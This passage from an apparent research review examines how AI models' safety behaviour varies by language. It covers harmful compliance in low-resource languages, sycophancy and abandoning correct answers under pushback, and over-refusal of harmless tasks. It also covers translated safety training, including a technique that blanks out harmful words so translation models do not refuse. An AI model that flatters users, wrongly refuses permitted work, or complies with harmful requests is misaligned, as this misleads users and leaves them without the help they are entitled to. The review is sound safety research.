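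The evidence that models recognise harmful requests without refusing them is strongest in languages they know fairly well, such as the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B. In the least-resourced languages, recognition seems to weaken too, at least when harmful and harmless requests look alike. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar split. In many lower-resource languages, the signal of harm is still detectable but too weak to trigger refusal, and in some of those with the least text, detection fails as well. All of these studies needed access to model activations, so they tested open models, mostly with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Much larger commercial models may know Amharic or Yoruba well enough to fail differently, or not at all.

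## Do other trained behaviours also vary by language?

Developers also train models to correct users who are wrong and to help with harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Both behaviours vary by language, but not always in the way refusals do. Small open models agree with users more, and make more medical mistakes, in the languages with the least text. How often models wrongly refuse or remove harmless text does not track the amount of text in a language, and some models do it most in English.

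### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Training on human preferences can encourage it, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and invites the model to agree. They used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, or 4,950 per language and about 1.1 million tests in all.

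The models didn't write any answers. Each prompt came with two fixed answers, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines. In one prompt, for example, a user who eats only meat asks whether plants are mostly toxic. One answer says yes, and the other explains why a balanced diet includes plants. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of N tokens, the score is

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

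where tᵢ is the answer's i-th token. If the agreeing answer has the higher score, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. This amounts to picking the answer with the lower perplexity. Dividing by N stops an answer from losing just because it is longer.

A weak model answering freely in Lao might write something too garbled for a grader to tell whether it agrees with the user. Fixed answers avoid this problem. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that agreed with the user.

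| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Zero-shot (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

"Zero-shot" here means that a language is almost absent from ordinary instruction training. The five zero-shot languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. The "low-resource" tier includes Hindi, Persian and Malay, so it has more text available than the low-resource tier in most refusal tests.

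Fixed answers remove the problem of bad grammar, but poor understanding can still affect the results. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing answer about half the time, so a model's rate of agreement should move towards 50% as its understanding gets worse. Qwen's rate of 45.2% is about what we would expect if it behaved normally on a fifth of the zero-shot prompts and guessed on the rest (0.2 × 26.3 + 0.8 × 50 = 45.3).

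Guessing alone doesn't explain why three models went above 50%, or why several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages like Khmer and Lao. But in the published English examples, the agreeing answer repeats more of the user's words than the other answer, and repeated words are easy to predict. A model that understands little Khmer might favour the agreeing answer for that reason. Using disagreeing answers that repeated just as many of the user's words would have ruled this out.

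The prompts and answers were also machine translations. Two annotators per language reviewed them, and Shah and colleagues report that the two agreed 90% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how many translations were good.

The increase was about the same for every kind of topic. Between the high-resource and zero-shot tiers, Qwen's rate rose by 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics, such as diet and entertainment, and by 19.8 on safety-critical ones, such as drug use. Shah and colleagues find it alarming that the models offer no extra protection on safety-critical topics. Weaker comprehension could also explain the pattern, since a model that understands Khmer poorly would have as much trouble with a question about diet as with one about drugs.

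Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tokenizers that split words into many pieces. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with more tokens per word had higher sycophancy rates. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently, show almost no increase in sycophancy in the low-resource tier, which consists mostly of South Asian languages. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but these models also had more training aimed at those languages, so the tokenizers may not explain the difference.

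They also found that language family, script and resource tier together explained much more of the variation between languages than resource tier alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 13 of the 38 languages are the only ones in the study with their script, so a regression can fit each of them almost perfectly.

### Giving in and objecting politely

A model can also agree with a user because it doesn't know the right answer. To separate ignorance from giving in, Pokharel and Agrawal (*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, 2026) first asked multiple-choice questions without pressure, then objected to the model's answer, for instance by saying that most people disagree, and recorded whether it changed. The table shows results on 100 questions per language from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. "Gave up" is the share of correct answers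 that the model abandoned.

| Model | English, correct | English, gave up | Japanese, correct | Japanese, gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 51% | 37% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% | 64% | 60% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 26% | 76% | 23% |

Qwen was most accurate in English, but it also changed its answers under criticism most often in English. General weakness in a language would predict the opposite. If Qwen learned to defer to criticism mainly from English conversations, that habit may have carried over poorly to Japanese, much as refusals carry over poorly to Yoruba. The study covers only six languages, all with plenty of text. Changing an answer also isn't always a failure. When models changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct 40% to 45% of the time.

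The order of languages is different again when models are asked about opinions. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, asked three commercial models about 353 opinions on subjects such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of them in Arabic, 18% in English and 10% in Portuguese. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% in French and 2% in Portuguese. These models date from 2024, and agreement on a debatable question isn't necessarily sycophancy. A model might express different views in Arabic and French, and presenting the opposite opinions as well could test this.

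When models object to a false statement, how clearly they do so can vary by language. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts came from a student or professor who mentioned the false statement while asking for reading material. When models objected in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of their answers only hinted at the mistake. The pattern doesn't match the amount of text available in each language, since Chinese has plenty. *Pushback in a Haystack* notes that it fits cultural conventions about indirect speech.

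At least in English, explicit corrections influence readers more than indirect objections do. English speakers rated a false statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after reading answers that explicitly corrected it, compared with 28.7% after reading answers that objected only indirectly. A test that counts both kinds of answer as corrections would not detect this difference.

### Refusing and removing harmless text

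Aziz and colleagues found more over-refusal in the low-resource languages they tested than in the high-resource ones. Among high-resource languages, over-refusal is often more common in English than in the others. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language, a harmless task that models sometimes refuse because the posts are hateful. Overall, the models refused less in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean than in English.

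The posts came from different collections, so the English ones might have been worse. But when Im and colleagues translated English posts into Chinese, the refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The models seem to have reacted partly to the English wording, although translation may also have softened some posts.

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, found an even larger difference in an older model, Llama 2 7B. It refused 61% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in English, 16% in Japanese and 1% in Italian. The test used different requests in each language, which may explain some of the difference.

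Refusal behaviour can differ even between French and German. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), mentioning a supreme court made several models refuse harmless requests more often. For the Apertus model, the effect was much weaker in German than in French.

Automated moderation makes both kinds of mistake on a larger scale, by removing harmless posts and leaving harmful ones up. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* argues that both happen because systems judge a message by its words instead of by what it does. Sap and colleagues (2019), whom the review cites, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The AfriHate paper (2025), which presents hate-speech data in 15 African languages, notes documented cases where moderation was absent and others where posts were censored because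 of keywords taken out of context.

The review also tests five open systems in 11 languages on sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. Some sentences are harmless but resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Others are hateful but contain no slurs or swearing. The table shows results, in percent, for a keyword list and two guard models.

| Language | Keywords: harmless flagged | Keywords: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
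| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 52.7 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| German | 30.6 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 | 54.3 | 23.0 | 24.3 | 61.2 | 5.7 |
| Arabic | 4.3 | 100.0 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The keyword list's Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so it matched none of the Hindi speakers' posts. Judged only by wrongly flagged posts, the list would therefore seem to treat Hindi speakers best.

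A larger guard model didn't help much in the languages where it performed worst. Increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its AUC for separating hateful from harmless sentences only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and left it at 0.54 in romanised Hindi. In the other nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Native speakers can tell the Arabic sentences apart with a balanced accuracy of 86%, so ambiguous sentences don't explain the model's low score in Arabic.

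The review presents Arabic as a language in which PolyGuard both flags too much harmless text and misses too much hate. The evidence for the first claim is weak. Even if a system were equally accurate in every language, one language would score worst by chance. With ten languages, 100 sentences in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is 9.2 percentage points. By this kind of test, the differences between languages in how often the two larger guard models flagged harmless text were no greater than expected by chance, but the differences in how often they missed hate were greater.

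The review has three authors, all with ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems fail. Their data and models are public, though, so others can repeat the test. The test was also unusual for the guard models, which were built to screen requests to chatbots rather than hate speech on its own.

### Truthfulness, toxic output and medical answers

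Differences in truthfulness between languages can be small. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models on professional translations of TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and found a smaller gap between languages than expected. According to *KatotohananQA* (2025), which extends the test to Filipino, the models did best in English and worst in Basque, the language with the least text. Across Pokharel and Agrawal's six languages, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on TruthfulQA ranged from 73% to 80%, but Llama's from 37% to 57%.

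Toxic output seems to follow the amount of text in a language more closely. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites PolygloToxicityPrompts (2024), which found that the fewer resources a language has, the more toxic text models write in it.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. *HealMed* (2026) has 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy on questions with fixed answers was lower than in English by 2 to 4 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 points in Swahili, and 28.9 points in Zulu.

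Translation errors probably don't explain losses that large. Replacing the machine translations with the experts' versions changed scores by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, raising some and lowering others.

Ten of the models also wrote free answers, which a language model graded. It gave an overall score below 3 out of 5 to 10.3% of answers in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Much of the problem was the quality of the language. In Zulu, 64.2% of answers had faulty terminology and 52.7% had major fluency problems, while 22.5% had a low safety score. Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and none in English, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused none in either language.

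A gap can also appear in a language with plenty of text, such as Chinese. Xu and Hu (2026) found in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B underestimated the severity of depression more often when prompted in Chinese than in English.

### Could general language weakness explain these gaps?

Medical questions are a useful comparison because answering them takes knowledge of the language and of medicine, but no training in when to refuse. *HealMed* found modest losses on such questions in Thai and steep ones in Swahili and Zulu. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, refusals similarly fell a little in the medium tier, which includes Thai, and steeply in the low tier, which includes Swahili. A model could do badly on both tests because it is bad at Swahili.

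Changes in sycophancy match changes in refusal less closely. From high- to low-resource languages, refusal rates fell by similar amounts in Llama 3.1 8B (51 points) and Qwen2.5 7B (57 points). But between Shah and colleagues' high- and low-resource tiers, sycophancy rose by 7 points in Llama and 16 in Qwen. The two studies used different languages, so this is only weak evidence that the behaviours fail separately. Qwen also gives up correct answers most often in English, which weakness in a language can't explain.

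If a gap between languages comes from a model's weakness in some of them, better models should narrow it even without safety training in those languages. The strongest models in HealMed fit this prediction. GPT-5.4's free-form answers, for example, averaged 4.31 out of 5 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

In *Safer in Translation?*, Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found a similar change between model generations. They had native speakers translate 500 questions containing false beliefs about cancer into five Indian languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo fully corrected the belief 47.5% of the time in Hindi and 10.0% in Tamil. GPT-4o did so 84.5% of the time in Hindi and 85.3% in Tamil.

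Palnitkar and colleagues also list a score of 5.8% for GPT-4o in English, taken from the original English study. That score would make GPT-4o far safer in Tamil, but the original questions were designed to mislead models, and Palnitkar and colleagues didn't rerun the English test on their 500 questions. Translation may have made the questions less misleading, as it seems to have weakened the requests that Lee and colleagues had translated from English into Korean.

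## Is machine-translated training text a cause of weaker refusal?

Machine-translated training text may be a cause of weaker refusal, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Such a test would train some models on native text and others on translated text, give them all the same safety training and compare their refusals. Indirect evidence suggests that translated text could weaken refusals somewhat by leaving models worse at recognising harm. There is better evidence that too little safety training in a language is a cause.

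### Why a correlation would prove little

Languages with a lot of machine-translated text also tend to have little text overall, few safety examples and poorly translated tests. If models refused less often in those languages, any of these four factors could be the cause.

Statistical adjustment can separate the effect of machine-translated text from the effect of scarce text only if the two sometimes occur without each other. A researcher would need some languages with plenty of text, most of it translated, and others with little text, hardly any of it translated.

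The necessary data are also missing. Thompson and colleagues could estimate the share of sentences with a translation for only 54 languages, and developers rarely publish how much text a model saw in each language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) grouped languages by how much text each had in a public web collection, because the amounts in the models' own training data are unknown.

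### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Too little text of any kind | Adding text in the language strengthens refusals, even if the text is translated |
| Poor translations in the training text | Given equal amounts of text, models trained on native text refuse more reliably |
| Narrow topics in translated text | Refusals are weakest on subjects that translated pages rarely cover, and better translation doesn't help |
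| Little safety training in the language | Safety examples in the language restore refusals without new pretraining |
| Words split into many pieces | Refusals are weakest where the tokenizer splits words most, whatever the amount of text |
| Concepts of harm that don't carry over | Refusals fail mainly on requests that depend on local groups, customs or slang |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. But deleting all the translated pages in a language should weaken refusals if scarcity is the main problem and strengthen them if poor translation is.

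In Ivanova's test, harmful compliance rose with each step down in a language's resources, as we would expect if scarce training text weakened refusal. But understanding a language isn't enough to make a model refuse in it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, native speakers judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of harmful Yoruba requests, and it refused 55%. GPT-4o Mini understood 72% and refused 1%. More Yoruba text might improve GPT-4o Mini's Yoruba, but something else must explain most of the gap between the two models' refusal rates.

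If the translated web text in a language consists largely of lifestyle advice, a model might learn few words for weapons from it, though the native text in a small language might not contain many either. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest prompt-specific gaps clustered in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Nobody seems to have compared the subjects of a language's web text with the kinds of request that models fail to refuse.

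**Word-splitting.** Shah and colleagues suggest that a model may struggle to apply its safety training when a tokenizer breaks the relevant words into fragments. Nawal and colleagues' results suggest that script is not the main factor. They measured how often ten models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request, a step before answering it. The average rate was 46.9% in English, 30 points higher in Haitian Creole and 27.5 points higher in Igbo, although all three use the Latin alphabet. It was 28 points higher than English in Lao but only 11 points higher in Hindi, although both use non-Latin scripts. Poor test translations explain little of the increase in Igbo, which was still 23.3 points among requests that passed the strictest translation check.

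*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in 12 South Asian languages, rules out missing characters as a cause because two tokenizers recognised everything in 5,000 translated prompts. But neither tokenizer belongs to a chatbot in the test. They also average only 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word, far fewer than Qwen's tokenizer uses for Telugu.

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer fault that breaks up words in scripts such as Devanagari, where vowels are often marks attached to consonants. The result looks like a shortage of data, so developers may pay for more text that cannot help. But the fault does not affect Cyrillic, so it cannot explain why Ivanova's model answered about 90% of harmful requests in Tajik and Bashkir.

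**Concepts of harm.** Theft and weapons are familiar everywhere, so a missing concept probably doesn't explain the gaps that Zhang and colleagues found on those topics. Local references do seem to affect which requests a model answers. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and replaced generic details with local ones, models complied about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. A lack of local knowledge could therefore explain particular failures without explaining why the overall failure rate is higher in one language than another.

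### The attempt to find the faulty training stage

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, made an early attempt to find out which stage of training causes the gap, and concluded that the bottleneck is in pretraining. Their experiments are consistent with that but don't rule out poor safety data as the cause.

They first tested GPT-4 with harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model from Meta, translated the requests into each language and the answers back into English. GPT-4 then labelled each answer harmful, harmless or irrelevant. An answer counted as harmless if it recognised the harmful intent and refused, and as irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the point.

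Their harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + harmless answers)

This rate averaged about 1% in the high-resource languages and 30% in the low-resource ones. (The paper's text gives 35% for the low-resource languages, but the figures in its table average 30%.) About a quarter of the answers in low-resource languages were irrelevant, so harmful answers made up about 22% of the total.

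Shen and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B, because they could compare it before and after safety training. They used NLLB to translate an English safety dataset into several languages and trained the model on good answers in all of them. They also tried adding reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. They tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 as well. The table shows averages over five high-resource and five low-resource languages.

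| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap (points) | Relevant answers, high-resource | Relevant answers, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Trained on good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 | 90.8% | 36.8% |

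The gap in harmful response rates between high- and low-resource languages was small before safety training and much larger afterwards. Training on good answers cut the rate by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. For Meta's version, the reductions were 41.8 and 23.4 points. The paper lists each high-resource reduction as 3 points larger, apparently because they were calculated from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%. After correction, the reductions are still larger in high-resource languages, but by a smaller margin.

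Shen and colleagues argue that the safety data can't be responsible, because they used equal amounts in each language. They infer that the model had seen too little low-resource text in pretraining to benefit. But NLLB translated all the examples, and its translations into Igbo or Kamba were probably much worse than those into Spanish. Poorly translated safety examples could have produced the same result even if pretraining had been adequate.

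The reinforcement learning has a similar problem. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, where guessing would score 50%. Training a model on random scores in Hausa is unlikely to teach it to refuse in that language. Shen and colleagues again attribute the reward model's failure to scarce pretraining text, but the reward model also learned from translated examples.

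The harmful rates also cover very different shares of the answers. In low-resource languages, 63% of the chat version's answers were irrelevant, so the 57.0% applies only to the remaining 37%. Multiplying the averages puts the harmful share of all answers at roughly 21% in low-resource languages and 32% in high-resource ones. By that measure, the chat version produced harmful answers less often in low-resource languages, probably because so many of its answers there were irrelevant.

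Shen and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly by giving the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining in several languages. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource languages (68.2% compared with 70.6%) and high-resource ones (55.0% compared with 57.4%), so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

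ALMA was also a poor choice for this test. According to *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023), which introduced it, the additional single-language text was in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. None of these was among the five low-resource languages in the Llama tests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what more Hausa or Igbo text would do.

Lemofouet and colleagues nevertheless cite Shen and colleagues when they link safety failures to uneven pretraining, although they also blame scarce native safety data and poor transfer between languages. Even if Shen and colleagues are right that the cause is too little pretraining text, they did not measure how much of that text was translated.

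### What later training experiments found

Newer experiments show that safety training can greatly reduce harmful compliance without changing pretraining. Neuwinger and colleagues trained existing chat models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then tested them on HarmBench requests in up to 60. Average harmful compliance fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo 3 7B. Compliance fell almost as much in languages not in the safety data.

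Some of Olmo's improvement came from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. It refused 19.8% of the matching harmless requests after training, up from 2.7%. Llama's refusal rate on those requests barely changed (4.5% to 5.3%), but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, another set of mostly harmless requests. The averages also combine languages with very different amounts of text, so the training may have worked less well in the languages with the least text.

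Still, these results are hard to explain if pretraining sets a fixed limit. They also show that machine-translated safety examples can work, since Google's Gemma 4 31B translated the request templates and wrote the answers. Perhaps the earlier attempt failed because NLLB's translations were too poor. Llama 3.1 may also have learned more from its pretraining than Llama 2 did, which would make it easier to train. Training both models on each set of safety data would help distinguish these explanations.

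Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to isolate the effect of safety training by comparing four models with versions that had lost their refusal behaviour. The difference in unsafe answers within each pair measures how much protection safety training provides, separately from how well the model knows the language. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, this protection was fairly even across English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In Llama 3.3 it was less even, but slightly stronger in Thai than in English. Yoon and colleagues suggest that targeted training may have helped, because Thai is the only non-English language in the test that Llama 3.3 officially supports.

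This fits the view that safety training in a language matters, but a result from one language in one model is weak evidence. The test also includes no language as small as Khmer or Yoruba. And a model whose refusals were removed after training may differ from one that was never trained to refuse.

Pretraining can still influence safety. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that models given pretraining text designed to shape their values resisted harmful requests better than comparison models, whatever share of later training consisted of safety examples. The safety examples also helped a great deal, but their benefit mostly levelled off once they made up 5% of the later training data. This result does not imply that ordinary translated web pages have a similar effect.

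### How strong is the indirect evidence for a link?

In the most relevant result, Velasco and Roque's models were worse at detecting toxic Indonesian text after pretraining on translations than after pretraining on native text. If translated text also makes a model worse at recognising harmful requests, the model may refuse fewer of them. This would fit the lower harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found for harmful requests in low-resource languages.

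But sorting comments is a different task from refusing requests. An insult can depend on a single culturally loaded word, while a request for help with a burglary is usually clear from its literal meaning. Velasco and Roque also trained their models for the task on English examples machine-translated into Indonesian, then tested them on native Indonesian text. Pretraining on native text may have helped the models cope with that mismatch without giving them a better grasp of harm.

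Other evidence suggests that any harm from translated text could be small or easy to offset. In Doshi and colleagues' Hindi and Gujarati experiments, filtering the translated text and adding a little native text nearly offset the harm on ordinary tasks. Where native text is very scarce, adding translations usually improves a model, which could make its refusals more reliable too.

Some models are least safe in English, which also counts against the claim that translated text is a major cause of weaker refusal. English was the least safe language for more than a third of the model configurations in Zhang and colleagues' main test, even though much less English web text appears to be translated. Neuwinger and colleagues also found Llama 3.3 less safe in English, but they found the opposite for Olmo 3.1. Developers draw on much the same web, so if translated text usually determined how safe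 a model was in each language, we would expect the differences between languages to be more similar from model to model.

The reversal shows that other factors can outweigh any effect translated text has, but translated text could still contribute to weaker refusal. A developer might have offset weak pretraining in Bengali with a lot of Bengali safety training, or neglected safety in English.

### Languages that translation services do not support

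Low-resource languages that no translation service supports could provide a natural experiment, because site owners can't easily fill the web with translations into them. If translated text weakens refusals, models should refuse more reliably in these languages than in supported languages with the same amount of text. If scarcity of text is the problem, refusals should be about equally reliable in both.

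Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba seem at first to be such a pair. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* used Pidgin requests that a native speaker translated without software, and Yoruba requests that Google Translate produced and a linguist corrected. Refusal rates across the six models averaged about 36% in English, 30% in Pidgin and 10% in Yoruba.

One would expect this pattern if translated text did harm, but Pidgin's similarity to English explains it at least as well. Qwen3 32B, for example, understood 87% of the Pidgin requests and 8% of the Yoruba ones. Using a human translator also doesn't establish that no translation service supports Pidgin.

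In Faruna's small test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused less often in Igala than in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. If translation services don't cover Igala, its low refusal rate is evidence against machine-translated text being the main cause. But Igala also has the least digital text of the four languages, and the model refused only about one fewer request in Igala than in Hausa.

The GPT-4 results from Shen and colleagues allow another possible comparison, using the Kenyan languages Kamba and Luo. NLLB supports both, but Meta released it only in 2022, less than a year before GPT-4 came out. If older services did not cover these languages, GPT-4 was probably trained on little machine-translated text in either. Its harmful rate was 28% in both, close to the average of 31% in the other seven low-resource languages. That gives no sign that having less translated text helped, but nobody has checked how much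 Kamba and Luo text was in GPT-4's training data or where it came from.

Refusal is very weak in some languages that translation software supports. Ivanova used Google's paid translation service for Tajik and Bashkir, the two languages in which the model refused least. This also fits either explanation, because both languages have little text.

Even a list of the languages that translation services support wouldn't show whether machine-translated training text weakens refusal. A service may have added a language after a model's training text was collected, so the date support began matters more than whether the language is supported today. Tests may also be better in unsupported languages, because people have to write or translate the requests, while software can translate them into supported ones. A fair comparison would use human-written requests in every language and match languages by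 their amount of native text and their similarity to larger languages, but the available data don't allow this.

### The missing experiment

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) treats uneven pretraining and uneven safety training as hypotheses that still need testing. It notes that testing them would require information about the training data in each language and controlled comparisons of both stages.

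Velasco and Roque came close to the necessary comparison by pretraining one set of models on 4.8 billion tokens of text translated into Tamil and another on 5.0 billion tokens of native Tamil text. But those models were trained only on Tamil. Commercial chatbots seem to learn refusal mostly from English examples and carry it over to other languages, so a useful experiment would need models trained on both English and the smaller language.

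Doshi and colleagues have trained small models on native English combined with either native or translated Hindi. Researchers could train a larger pair, give both models the same safety training in English, and test them on harmful and harmless requests written by Hindi speakers. If the model with translated Hindi refused fewer harmful requests but not fewer harmless ones, translated text would be a cause of weaker refusal. Adding the same Hindi safety examples to both models' training would then show whether safety training could remove the difference. Training a third model on the same English, with the translated Hindi deleted and not replaced, would show whether filtering out translations makes refusals better or worse.

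## What has been tried to make refusals even across languages?

Most attempts to make refusals more even change a model's safety training or add a separate filter, and leave the pretraining text as it is. Some greatly reduce unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali and Korean. In Swahili, results range from a near-complete fix to almost no change, depending on the model and the method. Few of the studies measured over-refusal, so some of the improvement may come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

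### Safety training on translated examples

The simplest remedy is to translate English safety examples and train on them. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues created 50 English examples, 15 of them about unsafe requests, translated them into nine languages and trained ChatGPT on the result. When users were deliberately seeking harmful content, the share of unsafe answers fell from 80.9% to 60.0%. Adding more safety examples made the model safer but less useful.

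*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* compares ordinary fine-tuning with newer methods. For fine-tuning, the researchers had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of XSafety's proofread translated requests, in the same language as the request. They trained the models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, for which the training had no safety examples.

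The table shows failure rates in percent on MultiJail and on 500 GPT-4o-translated requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public set. Failures include garbled and irrelevant answers as well as unsafe ones, so the rates overstate how often models comply with harmful requests. "Distilled" refers to self-distillation, explained in the next part.

| Model and language | MultiJail, original | MultiJail, fine-tuned | MultiJail, distilled | PKU, original | PKU, fine-tuned | PKU, distilled |
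| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 22.2 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 94.9 | 96.2 | 67.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, Javanese | 19.7 | 35.9 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, ten languages | 21.7 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bengali | 14.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Swahili | 69.5 | 50.8 | 4.1 | 65.2 | 33.6 | 2.8 |
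| Llama 3 8B, Javanese | 39.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 22.8 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ten languages | 21.2 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Fine-tuning had inconsistent effects on Qwen3 across the two tests. On MultiJail, it seemed to help in Bengali, which the safety examples covered, do nothing for Swahili and make Javanese much worse. On the second test, Bengali got slightly worse and Javanese slightly better. Llama 3 improved in all three languages on both tests, including Swahili and Javanese, which had no safety examples.

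But fine-tuning badly damaged Llama 3. Its average score on a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages fell from 48.2% to 17.7%, worse than guessing among four options, and its Yoruba score fell from 30.6% to 2.9%. One possible reason is that the model had started refusing exam questions. It's hard to tell whether it had, because the researchers mention tests on harmless requests but report no results from them. Qwen3 lost about 5 points on the exam and gained 9 on school mathematics.

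Including a language in the training data doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *MPO* used Google Translate to translate 100 English examples into six languages, including Swahili. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on these examples, its failure rate in Swahili rose from 37.8% to 39.4% on MultiJail but fell from 48.6% to 17.3% on another set of translated requests.

Translating harmful requests on a large scale is difficult because the language models used for translation often refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues got around this by replacing the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks. A model translated the remaining sentence, then filled the blanks in the target language. This method produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests. Training on such data sharply reduced harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, but also increased over-refusal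 on at least one test.

Model size may also matter. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that large models such as Llama 70B kept strong safety behaviour across 12 European languages with little loss of performance, while smaller models struggled, especially in the languages with less text.

### Self-distillation from English

Translated answers can contain mistakes, and good ones cost money. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, the researchers avoid both problems by having a model learn from its own behaviour in English. They start with two copies of the same model, a "teacher" and a "student":

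1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. The student writes an answer. At each token, both copies give their probabilities for what should come next.
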